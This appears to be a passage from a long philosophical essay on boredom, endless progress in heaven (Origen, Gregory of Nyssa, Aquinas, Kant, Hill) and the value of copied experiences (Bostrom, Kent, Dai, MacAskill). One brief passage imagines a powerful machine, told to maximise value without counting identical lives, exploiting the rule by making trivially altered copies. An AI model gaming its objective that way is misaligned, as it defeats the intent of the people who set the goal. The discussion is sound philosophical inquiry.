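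One reader of the essay objected that a musician who has spent a lifetime analysing a Bach partita need not lose interest in it, though this is the sort of activity Yudkowsky says we should vary. Another suggested that people who watch the same film repeatedly notice something new each time. A third replied that counting this as novelty stretches the word far beyond its ordinary meaning. The exchange shows a weakness in the theory, because if any activity that people still enjoy must contain hidden novelty, we cannot use the theory to decide which repetitions to avoid.

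Yudkowsky wants roughly the human amount of boredom, because it is a human value. As an example of too much boredom, he imagines aliens who tire of things so quickly that they never play a game long enough to become good at it, and he thinks we would find their civilisation chaotic. His argument gives people who share the value a reason to preserve it, but much less reason to someone who would happily lose it, such as the reader who saw no objection to turning into pure pleasure once nobody else needed help.

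### What is wrong with Peer

Peer is a computer copy of a person, living in a simulated world of his own. He has built an "exoself", a program outside his conscious mind that adjusts what he cares about. At random intervals, it gives him a new vocation and makes him love it. He studied the human brain for 67 years and later turned to comic operas. He now makes table legs and hopes to reach 200,000, but he knows that the exoself will probably change his mind first.

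The number of table legs makes his life sound worse than it may be. At one an hour for eight hours a day, 162,329 legs would take about 56 years, less than he spent on the brain. In an endless life, this might be a long holiday. Still, he stops because a random timer goes off, not because he has learned all he can about table legs or because something better has come up.

Without boredom, Peer has therefore lost a crude but useful signal that an activity has stopped being worth his time. The timer doesn't track this, so it might take him away from studying the brain a week before a great discovery and leave him carving table legs for decades after he last learned anything useful from it. Pearce's proposal would avoid this, because Peer would still love table legs, but slightly less as he learned less from them. Gershman's agent would have given them up as soon as it could predict how each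 one would turn out.

Suppose Peer repairs the exoself so that it moves him on whenever he stops learning. He is content, learns, and approves of the arrangement. Hedonists, who think that wellbeing consists of pleasure and the absence of pain, would object to his life only if another would be more pleasant. They would accept even the random timer if he enjoyed himself as much with it.

Peer also seems to fare well on theories that equate wellbeing with getting what one wants, since he wants to carve table legs and does. But Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) raises a problem for these theories. Parfit imagines offering to addict you to a drug that gives no pleasure, but that you will want intensely every morning and can always have. Accepting would satisfy many extra desires, yet most people would refuse. Parfit suggests counting only people's desires about how their lives as a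 whole should go. Peer passes this test if he wanted such a life before he built the exoself. If he wants it only because the exoself makes him want it, his approval counts for little, because it could have made him approve of anything.

Other philosophers think that some things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want them. On their view, Peer's life is better when he proves new theorems in group theory than when he makes furniture. His isolation also counts against him, since he has lost interest in the people of the neighbouring simulated world and none of them will ever see his proofs. But these objections concern which vocations the exoself offers, and he could meet most of them by changing the list. Susan Wolf holds that a life has meaning when a person loves things that are worth loving and engages with them actively, so she could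 accept an engineered love of mathematics more readily than a natural love of making table legs.

None of these theories implies that it is wrong in itself for Peer to engineer his interests. But he may have made a mistake that he can no longer notice. People usually begin to suspect that they have arranged their lives badly when they feel dissatisfied, and the exoself removes Peer's dissatisfaction before he can ask what caused it. Popper's complaint about rulers who suppress criticism also applies to a single mind. Peer would be safer if the exoself switched itself off for a month every century and let him decide, with his old capacity for boredom restored, whether to turn it on again.

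## Whether heaven is rest or endless progress

Peer needs a program to keep him from tiring of what he does. Christians who believed in an eternal heaven had to explain what would keep souls from tiring of God, and a brilliant Christian teacher seemed to have said that souls had already tired of him once.

Origen of Alexandria, a third-century theologian, supposed in *On First Principles* that God first made a community of equal minds, who contemplated him. Most of them drifted away and became angels, humans or demons, depending on how far they fell. He compared them to a doctor or geometer who stops practising and slowly forgets the science. Many later readers took him to mean that the minds had had their fill of God, which they called *koros*, or satiety. How far Origen believed this is uncertain, because most of his Greek text is lost, an admirer toned down the Latin translation, and some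 of the bluntest statements of the doctrine come from his enemies.

If minds could grow sated with God once, they could do so again. Salvation would only return them to the place they had fallen from, and they might rise and fall forever. Augustine argued in *The City of God* that souls in such a cycle could not be truly happy even while they were with God, because they would either know that misery was coming or be happy only because they wrongly believed it was not.

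### Gregory of Nyssa's growing souls

Gregory of Nyssa, a fourth-century bishop in what is now Turkey, admired Origen but wanted a heaven from which nobody would fall. Sferlea mentions in *Réception de la théorie du progrès perpétuel au XIVe siècle byzantin* that scholars suspect the problem of satiety helped lead Gregory to his idea of endless progress. Theologians call this *epektasis*, or reaching forward, after Paul's remark in Philippians that he forgets what is behind him and reaches for what is ahead.

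Gregory of Nyssa argues in *Life of Moses* that a good has a limit only where its opposite starts, as death limits life. God has no opposite, so God's goodness has no limit. A finite creature can never take in all of an unlimited good, but it can always take in more. Gregory concludes that human perfection consists in "our never stopping in our growth in good" (quoted in Theopolis Institute's *Nyssa on perfection*, 2006), rather than in reaching a final condition.

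*Imagine That* (2016), a paper on the coherence of this doctrine, raises an obvious objection. A glass lowered into the sea is completely full, even though the sea is much larger than the glass. A soul could likewise be full of God and have no further to go. Gregory replies that the soul grows as it is filled. Suppose it can hold 10 units of goodness. Once God fills it, it stretches until it can hold 11, then 12, and so on. It never goes without anything it could have enjoyed, but it will soon be able to enjoy more. Its appetite grows as it is filled, so it is never sated. The historian of philosophy Richard Sorabji, quoted in First Things' *Dynamic eternity*, gives the same explanation of why Gregory's souls never feel satiety.

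Gregory's model is Moses, who had seen the burning bush and received bread from heaven, and then asked to see God as if he had seen nothing yet. God refused. In the part of the book translated as *Moses and the Vision of God*, Gregory treats this refusal as granting the request, because seeing God means never ceasing to want to see him. God also told Moses to stand on a rock, and Gregory says that standing still and moving forward are the same thing there. A man climbing a sand dune takes big strides but keeps sliding back, because he needs firm footing to climb. In the same way, the soul's fixed commitment to the good allows its experiences to keep changing.

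Gregory kept Origen's view that created minds are changeable by nature, and warned that anyone who stops in the race of virtue has begun the race of evil. Plato had thought that a perfect being could change only for the worse. Gregory could accept this about God, but he thought creatures are never finished and can stay good only by changing. He had earlier been less sure that desire would last. *On the Soul and the Resurrection*, an earlier dialogue, says the soul will resemble God, who has no desire or hope because he always enjoys what he contemplates, but it also compares the soul to a vessel that grows as God fills it.

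*Imagine That* doubts that the growing glass makes sense for a soul without parts. It considers replacing the glass with a rule, like the one that generates 2, 4, 6 and so on, but objects that the rule already defines the whole infinite series, so a soul containing the rule would already be infinite. This seems wrong to me, because a child who has learned to count in twos knows the rule but has counted only finitely many numbers.

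*A Christological Problem of Epectasy* (2024) raises a more awkward problem for Christians: if the redeemed love God more and more forever, each of them will eventually love God more than Christ did on the cross. This follows only if their love grows beyond every finite amount. If they instead closed half of the remaining distance to Christ's love in every age, they would never reach it, but their heaven would soon be static for practical purposes, like the society that approaches perfection by halves. Unless Christ's human love was unlimited, Gregory's followers have to accept either that the redeemed will surpass it or that their growth will become negligible.

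### Aquinas on why nobody leaves

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century Dominican theologian, thought that the blessed reach their final state and stop growing. He held that they see God's essence directly, in what is called the beatific vision. Gregory thought no creature could see God's infinite essence. Hjort explains in *Face to face* (2023) that, for Gregory, the blessed see God's energies, or activities, instead.

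In the article of the *Summa Theologiae* titled *Whether happiness once had can be lost*, Aquinas starts with arguments that it can be lost, because human beings are changeable and because the will can turn towards opposites. He then names Origen as his opponent and gives two arguments against him.

The first argument is about happiness in general. Perfect happiness satisfies every desire and excludes every evil. People want to be sure of keeping the good things they have, and they worry if they aren't. A perfectly happy person must therefore be certain that her happiness will last. If she is wrong, her false belief is an evil for her mind, so she was not perfectly happy. If she is right, her happiness will last. This argument turns Augustine's complaint into a proof. It seems valid, but it proves only that happiness which ends was never perfect, not that perfect happiness exists.

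The second argument is that people who see God can never lose that vision. Aquinas says people give up a good they have either because it is insufficient and they want something better, or because some drawback makes it tiresome. The vision of God lacks nothing, since God is the source of all goodness, and it has no drawbacks, so nobody who has it can want to be without it. God would take it away only as a punishment, and people who see God cannot do anything to deserve one. No other power could take it from them. Aquinas doesn't think this makes the blessed unfree, because he believes we choose among ways of being happy but cannot choose against happiness itself.

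Aquinas denies that the blessed keep improving. He writes that progress belongs to travellers, and that the angels are no longer travelling. In the *Summa contra Gentiles* he argues that anything still moving towards its end has not yet reached it. This is true of a walk to the shops, but not of dancing, which isn't an attempt to reach a particular spot on the floor. If the end is itself growth, as Gregory thought, a soul can have reached its end and still be growing. Aquinas could reply that a growing soul still lacks whatever it will gain later. On Gregory's view it does, but only because it can't yet hold more.

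Patheos' *Heaven. Afterlife 11* summarises Aquinas's answer to the worry about boredom, which is that people never tire of anything they view with wonder, and the blessed will never stop wondering at God. Their wonder lasts because no created mind fully comprehends God. Aquinas thought the blessed could see God's essence without knowing it as completely as it can be known. He and Gregory both rely on God's infinity, but Aquinas uses it to explain why the blessed never tire of the same sight, while Gregory uses it to explain why they always see more.

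Kallistos Angelikoudes, a fourteenth-century Byzantine monk, read the *Summa contra Gentiles* in Greek and was appalled. In Sferlea's reconstruction, he replied that desire could come to rest in God only if God were finite or if the mind stopped thinking once it arrived. Since God is infinite, and the mind becomes more capable as it reaches towards him, desire must go on forever. Kallistos denied that endless desire is frustrated desire, because the soul enjoys each thing it receives and there is always too much for it to take in. He added that the soul is at rest in one respect, since it no longer looks for anything other than God. Here he followed the seventh-century theologian Maximus the Confessor, who had called the final state an "ever-moving rest".

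### Leibniz and Kant

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz agreed with Gregory on this point. In the last section of *Principles of Nature and Grace* (1714), he wrote that even the happiness of those who see God can never be complete, because God is infinite and nobody can know him entirely. He added that happiness must be "a perpetual progress to new pleasures and new perfections", because complete enjoyment, with nothing left to desire, would make our minds dull.

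Leibniz's worry about dullness is a claim about minds, and someone who doesn't believe in God could share it. But he gives no evidence for it in that passage, and Aquinas would deny that it applies to people filled with wonder. Leibniz was less confident about whether the whole universe improves. In a 1715 letter to Louis Bourguet, he used a rectangle to represent a world that is always equally perfect and a triangle to represent one that has been improving since it began. He said he did not yet see how to prove by reason which was right.

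In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Immanuel Kant argued that we must assume the soul is immortal, because morality requires us to become perfectly good and we can only approach this through endless improvement. Six years later, in *The End of All Things*, he worried that nobody could be content with such a future, because a person's present condition would always be an evil compared with the better one ahead. She would therefore face an infinite series of evils, even if greater goods outweighed them.

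This is Herzen's complaint about progress, applied to a single life instead of a series of generations. It assumes that a lesser good feels like an evil to someone who expects a greater one. Simulated agents that compare each reward with an aspiration level do work this way, but people often enjoy dinner the night before a feast. Gregory can also answer that his souls are always full, and that they could not have held today what they will receive tomorrow.

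Kant also objected to a heaven where nothing changes. He pictured all of nature turned to stone, with a last thought and a last feeling that stay the same forever. The blessed would forever sing the same hallelujah, and the damned would forever wail in the same tone. He argued that thinking takes time, so a being who is aware of itself only in time would find such an existence equivalent to annihilation. His objection is strong against a heaven in which thought stops, but weaker against one in which people keep thinking about the same thing, as they might while listening to one long note.

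Kant reconciled the two pictures by treating both as guides to conduct. He thought we should act as if our lives will improve forever while our underlying commitment to the good never changes. This resembles Gregory's climber on the rock, but Kant did not mean it as a prediction.

### A Talmudic saying and a Qur'anic verse

Gregory might have liked a saying in the Babylonian Talmud (*Berakhot* 64a). Rabbi Hiyya bar Ashi reports in the name of Rav, a third-century teacher, that scholars of Torah have no rest either in this world or in the world to come. The proof is a verse from Psalm 84, "They go from strength to strength". The psalm is about pilgrims on their way to Jerusalem, and the saying is a compliment to scholars, so it would be rash to read it as a Jewish doctrine of the afterlife. An earlier page (17a) gives Rav a very different saying, in which the world to come has no eating, business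 or rivalry, and the righteous sit with crowns on their heads and enjoy the radiance of God's presence.

In the Qur'an, verse 18:108 says that believers who do good will live in the gardens of paradise forever and will not want *ḥiwal*, a move to somewhere else. In Marmaduke Pickthall's translation, they feel no desire to be removed from there. Abdullah Yusuf Ali's translation, in which they wish for "no change", makes heaven sound more static than the Arabic does. People can want to stay in a garden forever and still see new things in it. Verse 50:35 promises those in paradise whatever they wish, and says that God has more besides.

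Ibn Kathir, a fourteenth-century commentator, noticed the problem of boredom in Quran 18:108. He wrote that one might imagine a person growing tired of staying in one place forever, and that the verse rules this out. The verse doesn't explain how God prevents this boredom.

### Hill's defence of doing nothing

The dynamic view has become fashionable among recent philosophers of religion, partly as an answer to Bernard Williams's argument that an endless life must become tedious. A leading example is Eric Silverman's 2017 essay in the collection *Paradise Understood*. According to Turner's (2019) review of the collection, Silverman argues that moral, aesthetic, intellectual and personal progress in heaven is compatible with traditional belief. He also gives two reasons for thinking that a static heaven would not suit human beings. Christians expect to have bodies there, and it is unclear how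 embodied life could be heavenly if nothing changed. It is also unclear how creatures who live in time could pass into a state outside it. Silverman answers the worry about boredom by saying that God is infinitely rich, so there will always be more to know, experience and enjoy.

Hill thinks this answer has very little content. Painting a wall doesn't become more worthwhile if the wall is infinitely long. There may be infinitely many facts about what God can do, but that doesn't make learning them worthwhile, since a person could also spend eternity listing numbers. Hill says no defender of the dynamic view has explained what exactly the blessed would learn. He is also unimpressed by the idea of ever closer union with God. If the blessed keep approaching God but never become identical with him, he thinks they must approach more and more slowly, which reminds him of Tantalus, the figure in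 Greek myth whose food and drink stayed just out of reach.

The comparison with Tantalus is unfair to Gregory, whose souls receive something at every step. They also don't have to slow down if the distance to God is infinite, since a soul could then grow by one unit in every age without reaching a limit. But after a million ages the soul would still be infinitely far from God, and it is hard to see in what sense it would have come closer. Hill's complaint about facts is harder to answer, because it would apply even to an infinite supply of them.

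Hill's own solution begins by identifying an assumption shared by Williams and his critics, that people become bored unless something keeps them interested, much as Aristotle supposed that moving objects stop unless something keeps pushing them. Hill calls this "Boredom By Default" and argues that Williams relies on it without defending it. Williams first shows that categorical desires, such as the wish to finish a novel, are enough to give someone a reason to live. Later he treats them as necessary, so that a person without them will want to die. But losing one reason to live does not by itself make a person want to die.

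Hill argues that boredom arises when the world doesn't match a person's deeper desires and she can see no way of changing it. A protester outside parliament wants the world to be different, but she isn't bored, because she has something to do about it. Without that cause, boredom won't arise, just as a moving object in Newton's physics keeps going until something stops it. Someone with no desires could never be bored, but few people would want to live like that, so Hill looks for a more appealing example of a life without boredom.

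Hill finds it in what he calls stability desires. A person who wants to win the lottery no longer has that desire once she has won. If she wants to *remain* a millionaire, her desire is satisfied for as long as she keeps the money, but it doesn't go away. Hill then imagines a person who has only stability desires, all of them satisfied, and calls her state serenity. She isn't waiting for anything, so as long as nothing relevant changes, she can do nothing forever without getting bored.

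Stability desires also help with a difficulty in Aquinas, who says both that the blessed have nothing left to seek and that wonder keeps stirring their desire. These claims are compatible if the blessed desire to go on seeing what they already see.

The weak point is Hill's account of boredom. Westgate and Wilson's theory allows that the guard might want only to keep watching the security screen and still be bored because his mind wanders. Hill could say that the guard's situation no longer matches his desire, since he wants to watch and isn't really watching. But then serenity requires attention that never slips as well as the right desires, and Hill has not explained what would hold that attention, though Aquinas's wonder might.

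Hill discusses a different objection, which he credits to the philosopher Tim Mawson. A man whose only desire is to stare at a wall will never be bored if he has a wall, but we would not envy him or call his condition heaven. Hill replies that avoiding boredom and describing heaven are separate problems. His description of heaven draws on a Christian tradition of spiritual training that aims to weaken every desire except the desire for God, until a person wants only to remain in God's presence. He quotes Gregory of Sinai, a fourteenth-century monk who thought that hard work at prayer eventually leads to stillness.

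Hill does not see Silverman's point about bodies as a problem, since people with bodies can sit still. He also doesn't think inactivity would make the blessed solitary, because most people prefer to see a film in company even if they don't speak during it. Virtue is a harder problem, because it seems to require action. Hill answers that a good person in an irreversible coma still differs from a bad one in how she would act if she could. In 2018 he also rejected the idea that a static heaven must be timeless, but he has since changed his mind and defends a heaven outside time in *Eternal in the Heavens* (2024).

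Hill ends the 2018 paper by using a version of Williams's argument against the dynamic view. Any set of activities will eventually exhaust a person, and endless exhaustion would be unbearable, so an endless life of activity would be unbearable too. Believers will say that God can keep the blessed from getting tired. Hill answers that God could just as easily keep them from getting bored. He suspects that philosophers accept only the reply about tiredness because they can't stop working even on holiday.

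### Perfection without an infinite God

Gregory's argument requires something inexhaustible to grow towards and souls that can grow without limit. Mathematics might supply endless truths, though they would also have to stay interesting, as Hill's list of numbers illustrates. Souls that can grow without limit are harder to find, because minds confined to a finite region of space could not expand forever.

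Aquinas's argument about certainty would apply to any supposedly perfect happiness, including that of the settled towns. If the townspeople worry that their way of life might end, they are not perfectly happy, so they have a reason to make it as permanent as they can. But they could never be as certain as Aquinas requires, since an asteroid could destroy the towns or a reformer could change them. His claim that nobody could want to leave depends much more on God. It holds only if what people have contains every good. If Berlin was right, no society does. A woman in the towns could fully understand how good her life was and still leave for something the towns lacked.

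In Hill's argument, God only has to give people the right desires and keep their situation from changing. A skilled enough engineer could do the same for the townspeople, who would then never be bored for as long as the towns lasted. The engineer could do it just as well for the man with the wall, so anyone who uses Hill's argument to defend the towns still has to show that life there is worth wanting forever.

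## Whether repeating an identical experience adds value

An engineer who could give the townspeople lives they never tired of could also record the best of those lives in a computer and rerun it, with exactly the same thoughts, as often as her machines allowed. An exact repeat would be no more boring than the original. If each run adds as much value as the one before, a static future filled with copies of one life could be the best there is. That depends on whether the second run produces a second experience at all, and whether a second experience would be worth as much as the first.

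### One experience or two

Suppose two brains are identical down to the last atom and are in exactly the same conscious state. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) calls the view that they have two experiences Duplication, and the view that they share one Unification. He thinks the choice between these views has practical consequences. If Unification is true, copying a brain in severe pain adds no pain, so someone who cares only about the amount of pain has no reason to prevent it. Bostrom finds it far-fetched that torture could become less wrong because an exact copy of the victim's brain state exists somewhere else.

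If the universe is infinite, the problem arises even without machines that copy brains. Every possible state of a human brain has some tiny chance of forming by accident, so each almost certainly exists somewhere. On Unification, every experience we could cause would then exist whatever we did, so we could not add or prevent any pain.

Bostrom also argues that Unification would make it hard to learn from observation. Astronomers measure the radiation left over from the Big Bang at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, some observers with faulty instruments will read 3.1. Suppose one observer in a thousand makes that mistake when the true figure is 2.7, and one in a thousand makes the opposite mistake when it is 3.1. Then a reading of 2.7 favours a true temperature of 2.7 over 3.1 by 999 to 1. But if Unification is true, identical experiences count as one. There would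 be just as many different experiences of reading 3.1 as of reading 2.7, whatever the true temperature, so a reading would be no evidence either way.

A defender of Unification could say that an experience has more weight when more brains have it, and reason with those weights instead of the number of experiences. Bostrom expects any such revision to be less natural than Duplication, and this one seems to count the copies anyway. But the argument from evidence concerns only what we should expect to observe, so it doesn't imply that a second experience has any value. The argument about pain does bear on value, because anyone who thinks it is wrong to copy a brain in agony must also reject the view that there are two pains but the second doesn't matter.

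Arnold Zuboff defends Unification in *One Self*. He imagines your brain at one end of an operating table and an exact duplicate at the other, with a scientist feeding both the same signals. The scientist swaps a quarter of your brain for the matching quarter of the duplicate, then does the same with the other three quarters, and after each swap it seems that you stay where you were. Yet all your brain matter is now at the far end of the table, and if the scientist had exchanged the whole brains at once, we would say you had moved. Zuboff thinks the difference between exchanging the brains in stages and all at once is too slight to matter, and concludes that there was only ever one experience, which happened in both places. He compares it to a novel. Two copies of *Huckleberry Finn* are still one novel, and Huck survives if somebody destroys one of them.

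Bostrom replies that there are two brains on the table at every moment, each with its own experience, and that it makes no difference whether the brains changed places or exchanged their matter. Zuboff's comparison is also open to doubt. An experience is an event, so it may be more like a reading of a novel than the novel itself, and when two people read *Huckleberry Finn*, there are two readings.

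If Duplication is true, there must be some point at which one experience becomes two. Bostrom assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious, and imagines splitting one lengthwise, so that every wire becomes two thinner wires. Drawing an imaginary line down the middle changes nothing, and neither does moving the halves apart once they are insulated from each other. So the second experience must appear when the insulation goes in, because only then could each half keep running whatever happened to the other.

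If engineers insulated the computer one part at a time, a growing portion of the experience would exist twice. But they could also insulate every part at once with a material that let some signals through at random, then slowly improve the material. Bostrom thinks a sudden jump from one experience to two would then be arbitrary, so at some stage there might be 1.78 of them. Fractions below one are also possible, if a computer with unreliable parts runs the program correctly by luck. A pain whose quantity fell from 1 unit to 0.3 in this way would feel just as bad. There would be less of it only in the sense that there is less pain when one person suffers than when two do.

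Other people take such cases as a reason to stop counting. *Replication Ethics*, Adrian Kent's paper on copied lives, points out that we could treat any computer as several computers in parallel by mentally subdividing its wires, which gives some support to the idea that copies share one set of experiences. A forum post, *the ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds*, describes an "Ignore-Copies" view, on which the number of copies is not well defined and therefore cannot matter. That conclusion seems too quick, because we can sometimes compare numbers that we can't define exactly. Wales certainly has more hills than the Netherlands, even though nobody can say exactly how many it has. Bostrom's test also gives a clear answer for two computers in different buildings.

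### A thousand runs of Alice

Kent is mainly interested in what copies are worth. In his thought experiment, Alice, Bob and many others are 21 and dying of a disease that has spared their brains. We have just enough time to scan them and continue their lives as conscious simulations, each in a rich simulated world. We could run N different people once each, or run Alice N times. All the lives would be equally good. Each run is sealed off, so nobody outside observes it and no Alice learns of another. Alice's runs are also identical, since even the random events in her world come out the same way every time.

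Kent considers three verdicts. On full additivity, every run counts the same. Replication inferiority is the view that later copies add less, and replication futility the view that they add nothing. If one life is worth 1 unit and N is 1,000, the totals are:

| Verdict | Alice 1,000 times | 1,000 people once each |
|---|---|---|
| Full additivity | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Replication inferiority, if each run is worth 1% less than the one before | about 100 | 1,000 |
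| Replication futility | 1 | 1,000 |

The 1% figure is only an illustration, and the discount could be much smaller. In the formal theory that MacAskill defends for Forethought, a second copy of an experience adds almost as much value as the first.

Kent expects copies to be cheaper than new people, because Alice needs to be scanned only once. Suppose a scan costs 9, each run costs 1, and we have 10,000 to spend. If full additivity is true, we should scan only Alice and run her 9,991 times. If futility is true, we should run 1,000 people once each. With the 1% discount, the best plan is to scan about 200 people and run each of them about 40 times, for a total value of roughly 6,750. Someone who believes that copies are worth less could therefore still choose to make many of them.

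Alice cannot tire of her life, because in every run she lives it for the first time, and we cannot tire of copies of her that we never meet. So the explanation economists usually give for diminishing returns, that people get used to things and are less grateful for the eleventh orange than for the first, doesn't apply here. Kent still finds it hard to escape the feeling that a universe with a billion identical Alices is less interesting and less worth creating than one with a billion different people. He adds that if someone promised him an extra year of life, he would be barely more grateful to hear that they would also run exact copies of that year.

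Kent's feeling about the billion Alices may have more to do with the observer than with Alice. A universe can be dull to look at from outside even if everyone in it is having a wonderful time, and in this experiment nobody is looking. The experiment also raises a problem of fairness, which Kent partly acknowledges. If we run only Alice 1,000 times, 999 people die whom we could have saved, and it seems unfair to give her everything. A fairer test would be a case in which only Alice's scan exists and the machine has time for one more run. If futility is true, we have no reason to run it again.

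In *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe*, Schwitzgebel (2023) uses the example of a goldfish to argue that we have a reason to repeat an identical experience. The fish forgets everything after thirty seconds and swims round a ring-shaped pool every two minutes, so it sees the same reeds, stones and passing fish as if they were new. Schwitzgebel thinks that stopping the fish would harm it, however many identical laps it had already swum. He allows that the first lap may be special, so later laps could add less value, but he denies that a later lap could be worth nothing.

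The goldfish is already alive and wants to go on, whereas an Alice whose run never starts misses nothing. His argument therefore supports finishing a run more than starting one. Even that is a problem for futility, because if the second run has no value, we would lose nothing by switching it off while Alice was halfway through a sentence, provided the first run reached the end. She wouldn't notice, but that doesn't show that nothing was lost, since people who die suddenly in their sleep don't notice either.

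Kent sees no reason to care whether the runs happen at once or one after another. Replicas of Michelangelo's *David* both resemble the original and come after it, so someone could discount them for either reason. Simultaneous runs of Alice separate the two reasons, because none comes first. Someone who still discounts the copies must object to their resemblance, and so cares about variety rather than novelty.

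### Small glitches

Anyone who discounts exact copies must also discount near copies. Kent points out that a slightly different shade of red cannot make a worthless copy valuable, and the same reasoning applies to any number of runs. If 1,000 perfect runs of Alice are together worth only as much as one, then 1,000 runs that each contain a different brief glitch cannot be worth close to 1,000 times as much.

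Kent imagines telling a powerful machine to create as much value as possible, on the one condition that identical lives don't count separately. The machine would presumably find the good life that takes the fewest resources to create, then make copies of it, changing a trivial detail in each. To prevent this, we would have to give it a measure of how different two lives are and a rule for how value falls as they become more similar, and Kent doesn't claim to have either.

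The glitches are a problem for people who accept futility because they accept Unification. If red looks slightly different to the second Alice throughout her life, her experiences are no longer identical to the first Alice's, so even on Unification there are two sets of experiences. That small difference would take the second run from adding nothing to adding a whole life. The discount is more plausible if each Alice has her own set of experiences even when the two sets are identical, and the second set matters less.

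One can also run the argument in reverse. Two shepherds who spent their lives in the same valley may have had very similar experiences, but most of us think each life counted in full. If we made the two lives more and more alike, there would be no obvious point at which the second lost its value, so perhaps an exact copy counts in full too. This doesn't strictly follow, because the value could fall gradually somewhere between the shepherds and the Alices. Kent suggests that any sensible measure may treat all humans now alive as too different for a discount, though he is less sure about ants, cows and flatworms. He warns that other measures could become excuses for dehumanising disliked groups.

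### A hundred copies of everyone

In *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, the cryptographer Wei Dai tests the value of copies in a case where different people don't compete for the machines that run them. A powerful being called Omega tells you that all of humanity lives in a simulation, and that 100 identical copies of the simulation are running in step. The organisation that maintains them is almost out of money. Omega lets you choose whether the organisation keeps one copy and shuts down the other 99, or takes a bet with a 1% chance of saving all 100 and a 99% chance of losing them all.

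Both options save one copy on average, so full additivity gives no reason to prefer either. Dai would keep the one copy for certain, and guesses that most people would too. Under futility, the certain copy is worth 1 and the bet only 0.01. With the 1% discount, the bet is worth about 0.63. Dai calls the intuition "identical copy immortality", the idea that losing copies matters little as long as one survives.

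Readers offered other explanations for preferring the certain option. One said that people dislike risk. People avoid risks with money because their first hundred dollars are more useful than their last, but a reader replied that this doesn't explain why the first copy should matter more than the hundredth. Another reader thought the preference was self-interest. But each copy has a 1% chance of surviving either way, so self-interest favours the certain option only for someone who regards a copy's survival as her own. One reader chose the bet because dooming 99 copies for certain seemed worse than a gamble they all shared.

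The most useful reply added to the example the assumption that somebody else is certain to keep another 50 copies running. The reader who wrote it thought indifference between Omega's two options would then be more reasonable, but that shutting down all 100 copies and spending the money on a good time would be worse than either. A believer in futility could not agree that it would be worse, since the other 50 copies would make the 100 worthless. Anyone who does agree must therefore think that extra copies have at least some value.

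Dai recognised a further difficulty, which is that most people still mind dying here even though copies of them may exist in other branches of quantum mechanics or in other possible worlds. Dai suggested in the discussion that the intuition covers only copies that are fairly close to each other. Some limit of this kind seems necessary, because an infinite universe would already contain endless copies of every life we could create. Without a limit, both futility and a discount of 1% per copy would imply that no new life adds any value. But it is hard to see why the value of Alice's life should depend on how far away her double is.

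### Copies in pain

If a happy copy adds little good, a copy in agony seems to add little harm. If we had to choose between torturing Alice for an hour in 1,000 identical runs and torturing two different people for an hour each, futility implies that we should choose the 1,000 runs. With the 1% discount, they would be about as bad as torturing 100 different people. One of Dai's readers accepted that torturing 50 copies of a mind is no different from torturing one, but most people would probably find this very hard to believe.

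Chappell (2011), in *Value Holism*, explores a principle on which things count for less the less distinct they are, and applies it to bad things as well as good. He notes that if hens in factory farms have nearly identical experiences, their suffering is less bad in total than we thought, a result he calls "somewhat disconcerting". He also considers the objection that torturing a billion people must be worse than torturing one, and replies that we are picturing ordinary people with different memories and thoughts. He thinks the intuition is less clear if we picture a farm of brains in vats that all have exactly the same experiences.

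That may be so, but we have no experience of identical happy minds either. If unfamiliarity weakens the intuition that copied pain matters, it also weakens Kent's intuition that a billion Alices would be a poor sort of universe.

Chappell offers another test. Suppose you are a digital person about to split into 100 future people. Ninety-five will have exactly the same future, and the other five will each have a different one. You can improve either the shared future or the other five, by the same amount per person. Full additivity favours the shared future by 95 to 5, and futility favours the other five by 5 to 1. Chappell notes that you might care about proportions rather than absolute numbers. The shared future would then matter more because it makes up 95% of the total, whether there were 100 people or 1,000. This would explain why someone facing the split might favour the 95 and still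 see no point in multiplying everyone by ten.

Some philosophers accept that repeated suffering matters less. In *Passé Pains*, Bramble argues that even within one life, pains that have become "just more of the same" are no longer bad for the person who has them. Others treat this kind of conclusion as a reason to reject discounts for repetition altogether. An objection in Forethought's newsletter is that if a theory discounts repeated misery as it does repeated happiness, inflicting more torment of an already common kind makes the world almost no worse.

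Discounting copied happiness but counting copied suffering in full has strange results for lives that contain both. Say Alice's life contains 60 units of good and 20 of bad, so the first run adds a net 40. If the good counts for 1% less with each run while the bad counts in full, the 111th run adds about 19.9 units of good and 20 of bad. From then on, each new Alice makes the world worse, although she is as glad to be alive as the first one was. If later copies of the good add nothing at all, the second run already makes the world worse.

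A more promising approach divides the cases by what makes a life go well. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) argues that two copies with the same commitments have the same interests, so if wellbeing consists in fulfilling desires or projects, deleting one need not harm those interests. But if wellbeing depends on experience, each copy may have to count separately. Suppose Alice proves a theorem while she has a headache, and the same experience is then run again. She wants somebody to have proved the theorem, and the second run adds nothing to that. But the headache is bad because of how it feels, so it is bad in both runs.

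On this approach, a believer in variety can say that copied discoveries add little without saying the same of copied torture. The drawback is that it treats pleasure like pain. If a headache counts in full every time, it is hard to see why a perfect afternoon by the lake should not. The engineer who fills her machines with copies of that afternoon would then add value with each one.

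## Whether a varied world is better than a uniform one

The engineer who fills her machines with copies of one afternoon could have used them to run many different afternoons instead. In *The Saturation View*, which Forethought published as a draft in April 2026, William MacAskill tries to explain why that might have been better, using a theory that grew out of his work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney. He compares two worlds. In Variety, a vast number of people lead very good lives, hardly any two lives are much alike, and the best are only a little better than the worst. Homogeneity has just as many people, but each is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety and has exactly the same experiences.

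MacAskill thinks Variety is better. But nearly every theory of population ethics includes two principles that together imply the opposite. According to the Pareto principle, if two worlds contain the same people, and the first is better for some of them and worse for none, the first is better. According to Anonymity, two worlds with the same number of people at each level of wellbeing are equally good, whoever those people are.

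Suppose Variety contains only a sailor whose life is worth 8, a composer whose life is worth 9 and a botanist whose life is worth 10. If we raise the sailor and the composer to 10 without changing the kind of life they lead, Pareto implies that the world gets better. The improved world has three people at 10, as does Homogeneity, which contains three copies of the botanist, so Anonymity implies that the two are equally good. Homogeneity is therefore better than Variety.

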